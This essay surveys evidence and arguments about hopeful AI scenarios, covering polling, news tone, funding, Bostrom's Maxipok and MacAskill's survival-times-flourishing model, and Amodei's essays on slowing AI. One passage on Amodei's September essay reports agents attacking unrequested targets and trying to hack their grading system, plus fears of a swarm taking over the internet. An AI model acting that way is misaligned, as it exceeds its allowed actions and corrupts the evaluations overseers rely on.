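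The closest such measurement concerns bad futures. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) asked people what harm medical AI might do and sorted the answers into 17 types. In the control group, three types made up 79% of the answers. By the study's measure of diversity, answers were as varied as if spread evenly over about five types in the control group, eight among people who had read a story, and thirteen among people who had also discussed it interactively. This supports the modest claim that worldbuilding helps people think of things they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't show that they act on them.

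The Foresight Institute could test a course properly and fairly cheaply by letting a random half of the next few hundred applicants start at once and asking the rest to wait six months. It could then compare how many in each group had applied for a relevant job, started a project or given money. It would need about 270 people, fewer than entered the 2022 contest, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one from imagining an ideal society.

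The institutes could reply that the average effect is the wrong measure, because a course succeeds if it leads even three people in a thousand to spend their careers on something important. That is reasonable, but testing it would take a much larger trial or years of following up participants. Either would need a comparison group, because otherwise the course would get credit for people who were going to change careers anyway.

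### From personal goals to the long-run future

Findings about high heels and essay prizes carry over poorly to AI in 2045. A student who wants a good grade controls most of what matters and learns the result within weeks, while someone who hopes for a good future with AI controls very little of it and may never find out whether their effort helped. Oettingen's warning probably applies best to people with a definite job to do. Imagining the end of disease could lead an AI researcher to put off a tedious safety test, but a reader with no part in the work has little to put off.

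Climate research is a better guide, though people already know what climate action looks like and many have settled opinions about it. Opinions about advanced AI may be easier to change. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to help people imagine distant policy problems as episodes in their own lives. When the episodes felt close, attitudes differed more on satellites than on science funding, perhaps because people already had firmer views on funding. If views on superintelligence are held as weakly as those on satellites, one good story could change them, but a later story could reverse the change.

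*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) warns that when researchers leave out details of a future technology, participants fill the gaps themselves, sometimes from science fiction. Two readers of a one-page scenario about friendly AI may therefore respond to different futures. Detailed worldbuilding leaves fewer gaps to fill, but it also gives readers more details to dispute.

The finding most likely to apply here is that people need to see something they can do. This helps explain why the green city motivated people and why warnings work better with a remedy attached. In the Oxford study, people also supported AI regulation more when they thought it would work. A writer could therefore end a scenario for nurses with a trial their hospital could run next year, and a scenario for legislators with a bill. A scenario for the general public is harder to end this way, because there is little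 that everyone can usefully do about superintelligence.

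## Do good futures get less attention than catastrophes?

Hopeful scenarios can only help if people come across them, and their supporters say that few people do. The Future of Life Institute, explaining why it held its contest, called media depictions of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian". The Foresight Institute complains more narrowly that discussion of AI concentrates on a few paths, often with AGI, short timelines or centralised control, while people mention alternatives such as Tool AI and d/acc without working them out.

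Neither institute backs this up with figures. Some figures exist for fiction, news, public opinion and money, but the results are mixed.

### Fiction

The best-known survey of AI stories is by Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They went through 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

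- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that they will no longer need one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that AI will turn against them.

On this account, each hope is connected to its fear by whether people keep control. The 150-year lifespan Amodei describes belongs to the first pair, and the "race" ending of *AI 2027* belongs to the last.

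The survey shows that hopes for AI are as varied as fears, but not that they are as common. It could have found the same four pairs of hopes and fears even if 290 of the 300 works were grim. Many stories also contain both halves of a pair, as when robot servants in a film free a family from housework and then rebel. So we can't tell from this work whether fiction is overwhelmingly dystopian.

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars thought that the dominant stories about AI swing between threat and "myopic solutionism". Most positive stories, in their view, are too optimistic or treat AI as magic, while negative ones show AI taking over the world or threatening people's jobs and safety. They saw a lack of realistic stories about what people might want from AI in daily life, such as help with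 care for the elderly, cooking or finding friends. Chubb and colleagues suggest that such stories get less attention because they are less sensational and so attract less advertising money.

These are opinions, and the interviewers asked which stories were dominant and which were missing, so the scholars had little reason to answer that the balance was about right. Still, they said that believable hope was scarce, not hope in general.

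### News

News is easier to measure. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analyses 8,924 articles about AI that twelve English-language outlets published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models labelled each article's portrayal of AI as negative, neutral or positive. The percentages below are derived from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

| Region | Articles | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
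|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2,832 | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| China | 1,686 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| India | 3,167 | 14% | 27% | 58% |
| Middle East | 1,239 | 15% | 28% | 58% |

These articles were not "overwhelmingly dystopian." Even in North America, two thirds of them were not negative, and in the other three regions more than half were positive. An article can also be negative without being dystopian, as when it covers a copyright lawsuit and doesn't discuss the long-run future. The sample is slanted, though, because it includes *China Daily*, a state newspaper. It also ends in September 2024, before AI agents spread widely, and coverage may have become gloomier since.

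Piper and Pearman argue that North American newspapers are gloomy in general and not especially about AI. In a comparison group of articles that were not mainly about AI, language models rated 41% of the North American articles negative, against 15–25% of those from elsewhere. The claim is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because it is hard to know what a negative rating meant for these articles. In the published instructions, the models were asked to assess how each article portrayed AI, but the search that produced the comparison group also caught phrases such as "Air India".

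The language models also summed up each article's moral. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral, and the gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers allowed for the articles' negative tone. The researchers' list of cautionary words includes "trust", "fairness" and "transparency", so an article praising a hospital for using AI openly could count as cautionary.

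The tone of North American coverage also varied by subject. It was most negative about AI in politics, fairly negative about AI in law, media and entertainment, and generally more positive about AI in healthcare and finance. So medicine, the field with the greatest benefits in hopeful scenarios, already gets comparatively good press. An older study by Fast and Horvitz, summarised in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), covered 30 years of AI articles in *The New York Times*. It found growing worry about losing control of AI and also hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

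Bad news about AI is mostly about harms short of catastrophe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the risks reported in different countries and found that news outlets emphasise socioeconomic and environmental harm. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about those harms, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. News readers may therefore see a lot about lost jobs and fraud, and very little about extinction or a flourishing world in 2045.

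### Public opinion

The public is more worried than one would expect from the news coverage. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. In 2021, 37% were more concerned, 18% were more excited, and 45% felt both equally. Most of the change came by 2023, but concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

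People in other countries are less worried about AI, though not enthusiastic. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). "Mainly excited" was not the most common answer in any country, according to IT-Online. A June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries found that just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

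Questions about the longer run get similar answers. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults that February. 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be good. Most of the rest expected equal amounts of both. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting AI's effect to be bad and 23% expecting it to be good.

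AI experts are far more hopeful than the American public. In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts similar questions (Rossi, 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently*). The table combines figures from *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* and Pew Research Center.

| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on | Experts | Public |
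|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 56% | 17% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| News | 18% | 10% |

Experts may know more about what AI can do, but many also earn their living from it. They share some of the public's pessimism. For example, 61% of the experts and 50% of the public expected AI to harm elections.

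These surveys measure worry rather than attention. Someone can know all about AI's promised benefits and still expect to lose their job. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 30% of all adults think chatbots help their productivity, compared with 5% who think they hurt it. But 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and 71% expect it to make their personal information less secure. These worries have little to do with extinction, so a hopeful scenario written for these people would do better to explain how they would earn a living than to reassure them about superintelligence.

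### Money for safety and money for hope

The imbalance that the institutes complain about is clearest in philanthropy. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 funders of AI safety in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It estimates that they gave about $566 million in 2025 and will give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because some funders pass money to others on the list, so part of it is counted twice, and because the largest item, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 full-time staff working on AI grants.

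Funding for hopeful scenarios is far smaller. The Existential Hope programme's $485,000 grant, the 2022 contest's prizes of up to $100,000 and $25,000 in later Foresight Institute prizes come to $610,000 over several years, about a thousandth of what the safety funders gave in 2025 alone. This total leaves out salaries and any other projects, but even a total fifty times higher would be only about 5% of the safety money.

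This comparison is not quite fair, because most safety money doesn't pay anyone to describe a catastrophe. A researcher who tests whether a model lies is trying to make AI safer, and might be very optimistic about what safe AI could do. Some of these funders also pay for good outcomes directly. Jaan Tallinn, who founded and mainly funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, includes AI healthcare technology and "positive moralities" among his priorities, and the OpenAI Foundation has a separate programme for curing diseases. It would be better to compare the money for writing hopeful scenarios with the money for writing grim ones. Manifund doesn't give a separate figure for grim scenarios, but they must be a small part of the total.

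### The biggest advertisers of a good future

AI companies have far more money than either group. The technology news site TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in assets intended for philanthropy. That is 200 times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give this year, and it is only part of the two companies' wealth. If a tenth of it were paid out each year, charities would receive about $37 billion annually. Even a small share of that could end the shortage of money for hopeful scenarios, though work on them would then depend on the financial success of the companies they describe.

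Companies also have a much larger audience. Their spending on promoting AI's benefits is hard to estimate, because a free chatbot is both a product and an advertisement. By February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, up from 18% in 2023. The scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed blamed large technology companies, the media and science-fiction writers for exaggerated stories about AI.

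If "good futures" includes this sort of promotion, they get plenty of attention, probably more than catastrophes do. But an advertisement leaves out nearly everything that a worked-out scenario has to explain, including who controls AI, how people share the wealth, and how society got there. It might show a girl learning fractions from a patient AI tutor without showing whether her school still employs teachers, who owns the record of her mistakes, or what work she will do at 25. Amodei's essay is somewhere in between, because it is detailed about medicine but not about income.

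Critics of the institutes are right that AI attracts billions of dollars of enthusiasm, but the institutes are also right that hardly any of it describes a society. That leaves the question of whether detailed accounts of a future society really are rare.

### Counting the scenarios

Any count of hopeful and grim scenarios depends on which ones qualify. Suppose we count AI scenarios published between 2022 and 2026 that give a dated series of events leading to an outcome. A scenario is hopeful if most people end up safe and better off, and grim if AI, a war or a dictatorship has killed or subjugated most people.

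At least 24 hopeful scenarios qualify: the contest's 20 finalists, the two in AI Pathways, the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, and *AI 2040*. Amodei's essay and Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* don't qualify because they don't lay out a dated path. The British government's five scenarios count as neither hopeful nor catastrophic because they mostly describe mixed results.

Among grim scenarios, the "race" ending of *AI 2027* qualifies, but comparing that one with the 24 hopeful scenarios would be misleading, because two institutes have deliberately collected hopeful scenarios, while grim ones are scattered across novels, blogs and cautionary books. Only a systematic search of all of these could show which kind is more common.

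The number of hopeful scenarios is still informative on its own, mainly because it changes so much with the counting rule. Including all 144 contest entries would raise it to as many as 148. Leaving out the contest would cut it to four in almost five years, two of them from the AI Futures Project. If a scenario also had to explain how people would get an income once AI did most of the work, several would drop out, including two of the three prize-winning worlds described earlier.

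Detailed hopeful scenarios exist, but most come from a single competition whose rules required a good outcome. People who write scenarios for governments seem to produce fewer. The Government Office for Science had to add its most hopeful scenario separately, and the Centre for Future Generations left some good futures out. Officials have good reasons to prepare for trouble, but this focus means that the readers with the most power to bring about a good future may rarely see one described.

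The Foresight Institute's narrower complaint, that some paths are "rarely explored in detail", is better supported than the Future of Life Institute's. Foresight's own two scenarios are the main attempts covered here to work out those paths, apart from two of the contest's worlds that came close to Tool AI. One of those worlds kept AGI out of everyday life, and the other used it only as an oracle.

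### Is attention a fixed sum?

The imbalance would matter more if each story about catastrophe left people with less attention for everything else. Critics of extinction warnings have long made a similar argument, that talk of a distant disaster distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the idea between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

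The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the effect did not appear in the third experiment.

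This is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't simply push out another in people's minds. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats it as an example of a general rule. But the experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A front page has room for one lead story, and a minister can't spend the same hours on extinction and on biased hiring software. Money is less limited because the total can grow. The safety funders' total is set to more than triple in a year, so hopeful work could expand without cuts to the safety budget.

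The experiments show much less about hope. They compared one fear with another, and didn't test whether extinction stories make people think less about good futures. Participants rated AI's benefits as more likely than catastrophe, so the extinction warnings of recent years had not convinced them that disaster was more likely. The group that read about benefits could show whether good news makes people less worried about risks, but Hoes and Gilardi focus on distraction and don't discuss that group's results. Their data are public, so somebody could check. This would be worth doing because a positive message about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation in the experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta. However, the headlines about benefits praised what AI can do, so they were closer to advertising than to a worked-out scenario.

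## Should more effort go into making the future good or into preventing catastrophe?

Work on hopeful scenarios could grow without taking money from safety, but each funder and researcher still has to choose what to do next. Philosophers who think about the very long run disagree about that choice, partly because they use different estimates in the same calculation.

### Bostrom's case for safety first

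Nick Bostrom argues that preventing extinction matters much more than reaching a good future sooner, because the future could be very long. If civilisation could last a billion years, reaching a good state ten million years late would waste only 1% of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth about as much as reaching that state ten million years sooner. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which criticises this view, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that utilitarians who want the largest total of wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

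Bostrom later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good for the world as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is attractive because people can follow it without knowing what an ideal society looks like.

But the argument about delay shows only that safety matters more than speed. A future that is 5% worse throughout loses more value than one that starts late by 1% of its length. Bostrom argues that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. If so, survival is the hard part, and a very good future follows from it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator who rules the world for ever. That world could be terrible, wonderful or anything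 in between, depending on what the dictator wants, and a dictator who learned what was good might not care about it.

In another example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes accepting it as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse", but Maxipok still recommends doing so.

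The example refutes Maxipok as a strict rule, but it works only if the risk is small. If the terrorists had a 20% chance of success, refusing the government would be worth only 80, and accepting it would be clearly better. Someone who thinks AI is that dangerous can still use Maxipok as a rough guide.

### Why Amodei talks mostly about risk

Amodei reached a similar priority for more practical reasons. His 2024 essay on AI's benefits begins by explaining why he and Anthropic usually say more about the dangers:

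- *Leverage*: market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks.
- *Propaganda*: an AI company that praises AI seems to be advertising, or distracting people from the downsides.
- *Grandiosity*: company leaders who describe the world after AGI can sound like prophets leading their people to salvation.
- *Science fiction*: talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the subject seem unreal, and brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable.

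Of these reasons, only leverage helps to decide which work is worth more. The others concern how people talk about AI, and a charity with nothing to sell could ignore at least the worry about propaganda. Leverage is a strong argument for putting extra effort into preventing catastrophe rather than into medicine, because drug companies already have a strong incentive to use AI. The argument is weaker for the parts of a good future that nobody can sell. For example, companies have little reason to work out how people will share income once AI does most jobs.

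In 2026 Amodei wrote mainly about risk. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on 26 January (Kahn, 2026). In it he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. He also described a trap, in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly restrain it. He thought only a slight moderation was possible. Export controls on chips, he argued, would hold authoritarian countries back for a few years, and democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

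In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules under which independent testers would check the most powerful models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and governments could block models that failed. Anthropic had previously supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. Amodei wanted nearly the opposite for medicines, because drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process and he worried that AI's discoveries would overload it.

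By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was the incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

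His plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, then set common limits for companies in democracies, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

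*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation in November, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two steps that Anthropic has taken by itself. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

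Amodei's hopes have hardly changed. In the September essay, he still says that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. But he has changed his view of how fast the danger is growing and whether extra time would help, and under the leverage argument, those two questions should decide where effort goes. He still has not removed the obstacle he described in January, because the last step of his plan needs the cooperation of the same governments that he then expected to carry on regardless.

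### Survival multiplied by flourishing

The most developed case for the other side is a series of essays by MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse. Its supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), reduces the question to a product:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all the value of the future. F, for Flourishing, is the average value of the future if it does, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for a "best feasible future", which only one possible future in 10,000 would surpass. The model leaves out the risks of later centuries because it assumes that nobody can affect them now.

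Suppose that S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views.

| | S | F | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| One percentage point more survival | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| One percentage point more flourishing | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.088 |
| Perfect safety | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Flourishing raised to a half | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
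| Perfect flourishing | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 |

Near the starting point, raising F by one percentage point adds as much value as raising S by eight. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.02, the same as raising F from 10% to 12.5%. Perfect flourishing would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

The result depends on whether survival (S) or flourishing (F) has more room to rise. Forethought calculates that perfecting F would add 1.9 times as much value as perfecting S if S is 65% and F is 50%, 361 times as much if they are 95% and 5%, and almost 10,000 times as much if they are 99% and 1%. People who are more pessimistic about survival get the opposite answer. For an all-out race, Eli Lifland estimates a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and a 10% chance of a great future, which implies that about 40% of the futures without a takeover would be great. If a great future counts as 1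 and any other as 0, ruling out a takeover would add 0.30 to the expected value, while making every future without a takeover great would add only 0.15.

Forethought adds that saving the world may be worth less than it seems, because the worlds that need saving are probably badly run. Suppose that our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average the risk is 20% and F is 10%, as before. But someone who has just prevented a catastrophe has learned that the world is 95% likely to be badly run, so the future they saved has an expected F of only 1.9%.

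The reasoning is sound, but the fivefold drop comes from making the two worlds so different. If the well-run world had a 15% risk and an F of 12%, and the badly run one a 25% risk and an F of 8%, the averages would be the same and the saved future would have an expected F of 9.5%. Forethought also notes that the effect might run the other way. If AI can do far more with the same computing power than people now realise, a takeover is more likely, but a future without one could also be much better.

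The model assumes F is positive. If the average future contained more suffering than good, making survival more likely would make things worse.

### Why a great future might be a small target

MacAskill's estimate that F is below 10% may seem strange to readers of the scenarios in earlier sections. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion happy, free people, many cultures, no war and a restored natural world. They then look for ways it could still miss most of what was possible, perhaps without anyone there noticing.

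People might own digital minds as they now own software, which could be a terrible wrong on an enormous scale. If digital minds had full voting rights instead, they could soon outnumber humans and take over politics, which would be a disaster if human values have a special importance. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that never leaves the solar system could miss nearly all the value it might have created. Future people might also fill the galaxy with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no friendships and learn nothing. Whether that would be a triumph or close to a total loss depends on whether only experience matters or friendship and knowledge matter too.

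The essay doesn't say which answers are right. It argues that a single mistake can be both severe and hard to see, as many have been in the past. Slavery, for example, seemed normal to many people who lived with it. Today tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year, and the essay suggests that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

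A simple model shows how much one flaw could matter. It treats a future's value as the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. If all five score 0.9, the value is 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.1, the average score is still 0.74, but the value drops to 0.07. When each score is random and independent of the others, the average value is only about 0.03, and fewer than one future in a thousand has a value above 0.5.

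That model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. But a society that listens to criticism is more likely to get both freedom and animal welfare right, so its scores should tend to rise together. In the extreme case where all five are always equal, the average value is 0.17 and about 13% of futures score above a half. Great futures would still be in the minority, but they would be much more likely than the one in a thousand that the model gives when the scores are independent.

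Even if only a narrow range of futures is very good, future people might also reach one by deliberately aiming for it. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the argument that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. It replies that some people's selfish wants never run out, so they might keep collecting star systems. Others might sincerely try to do good but be mistaken about what is good, for example by spending everything on temples to the wrong god. These replies show that wealth doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but not how often it would fail to produce one.

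### What does "10% as good" mean?

The essays define a future's value through gambles, so a future with an F of 0.1 need not be miserable. It is exactly as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. If common-sense utopia were worth 0.1, a 15% chance of a best feasible future and an 85% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of that utopia.

Most people would find that absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious when value is defined this way, and that it could be wrong to take such a gamble even if its prospects were better. *Beyond Existential Risk* also grants that, by common sense, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% chance of extinction, would justify giving up common-sense utopia.

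Anyone who trusts these intuitions would use a higher F. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, and survival would usually lead to something about that good, then F is 0.8, the same as S. Perfect safety and perfect flourishing would each add 0.16, so the 36-fold difference disappears.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that it is surprisingly hard to find a plausible moral theory that makes great futures easy to reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, a great future has to use almost everything within reach in the best way. Capping the value of the whole universe doesn't help much, because the universe is so large that humanity's contribution would still be far below the cap. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a tidy theory. But a person can be more confident that the 85% gamble is terrible than in any theory that recommends it, and for them the case for better futures is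 much weaker than the illustrative numbers imply.

### Can anyone make F higher?

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view concerns tractability, or how much progress extra effort would produce. Forethought gives several reasons to expect slow progress.

People already want to survive, so those who work on safety mostly have to convince them that the danger is real. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to lower the risk of them all dying in a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. There is no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well, and people who would lose from some improvements, such as rights for AI systems, would oppose them.

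An organisation acting alone also has more ways to improve safety than to make the future good. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, for example, whereas only governments can agree on who owns other star systems. Building a new field of research may also take years, and superintelligence could arrive first.

The main reply is that safety once looked just as hopeless. A decade ago, people worried about AI takeover had few organisations to join or fund, and Forethought's researchers were sceptical too. There are now dozens of organisations. For work on good futures, Forethought suggests starting with small versions of the big questions, such as who may mine asteroids or what values to give today's AI models. The growth of safety work is encouraging, but it mainly shows that a field can learn to use money and talent. It is harder to tell whether those organisations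 have made an AI takeover less likely.

Forethought roughly guesses that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than that of survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these figures make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival, yet Forethought concludes only that it is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". That caution is wise, because for a reader who thinks the two problems are equally large, the same guesses about neglect and tractability give a range from a tenth to ten times, which hardly favours either side.

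A related objection is that efforts to improve the future won't have lasting effects. Extinction is permanent, or nearly so, but a good law passed in 2030 may make no difference by 2300. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that some matters could be settled permanently this century, including who controls advanced AI, what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. In their earlier paper on rapid AI progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave all such decisions to later, wiser AI systems, because some will come up before those systems exist. If the first wave of settlers could claim the galaxy permanently, for example, the rules would have to be in place before they left.

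This answer is plausible, but it depends on a forecast, whereas it takes very little forecasting to know that extinction is permanent. The answer also explains why so many of the proposed actions involve waiting. *Beyond Existential Risk*, for example, suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless renewed.

Waiting is also the best reply to the objection that nobody knows what a near-best future would be. MacAskill agrees that we know almost nothing about it and says that committing to a particular vision now "would be a great mistake". He would rather aim for viatopia, a state from which people can still reach whatever turns out to be best. His argument therefore gives little support to detailed pictures of life in 2045, except as a way to find out which decisions to keep open.

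### Could the two aims help each other?

Amodei believes a shared hope would make it easier to deal with the risks. He writes that people need an outcome that leaves everyone better off, "something to rally people to rise above their squabbles". Drexler's argument about sharing new wealth suggests how this could work. If two rival governments both expect the slower route to make them vastly richer, being a few months behind matters less to them, and they give up less by agreeing to limits. Plan A relies partly on this effect.

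In an early discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report on existential hope, one commenter wanted people to cooperate on reducing risk when someone creates powerful AI, but feared that they would instead quarrel and "all try to create personal eucatastrophes". Someone replied that concentrating on risks may lead people to overlook indirect ways of reducing them, and that aiming at "a positive intermediate state" would be better.

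The reply seems right about the kind of goal that could help. Rivals can all hope to survive, get richer and keep their options open. They are less likely to agree on a finished society such as To Light, and describing one to them might start the quarrel the commenter feared.

Some work serves both aims, whichever future people hope for. Stopping a small group from using AI to seize power makes permanent tyranny less likely and helps preserve a range of moral views. Slower AI development gives safety researchers more time, and Amodei writes in his September essay that it also gives the public more time to decide how to use AI. Forethought wants developers to give AI systems values good enough that the future would go well even if humans lost control of them.

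Other choices, such as the world government, put the two aims in conflict. People's time is also limited, so a lawyer who spends a year on property rights in space can't spend it on rules for testing AI models. Forethought recommends doing some of both and says people should often choose based on what they are good at. That is sensible advice for careers, but it gives little help to a funder deciding how to divide $10 million.

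### Does hope help the companies in the race?

If AI could soon cure most diseases, millions of people might die for each year of delay. A company that wants to move fast can therefore use a hopeful scenario to argue against caution. Amodei feels this urgency himself, because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without much argument, that all will be well if everyone does their job. His larger complaint is about Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and its competitors copy them. He says this also encourages the competitors to race to superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading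 company but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf points out that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. The sale took place less than two weeks before his November essay. On the other hand, the six-week delay in training was a real sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

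Warnings can serve a company's interests too. Quartz described Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI as partly "a positioning statement". Readers who distrust hopeful essays because a company's chief executive wrote them have the same reason to distrust his warnings. They would do better to judge both by what he asks companies to do.

The effect of a hopeful message probably depends on the kind of hope it offers. The message that lowered support for regulation praised AI's help for the environment and included no demands on AI companies. But Tool AI and Plan A would both hold companies back, so a company trying to move quickly would have little use for either as advertising.
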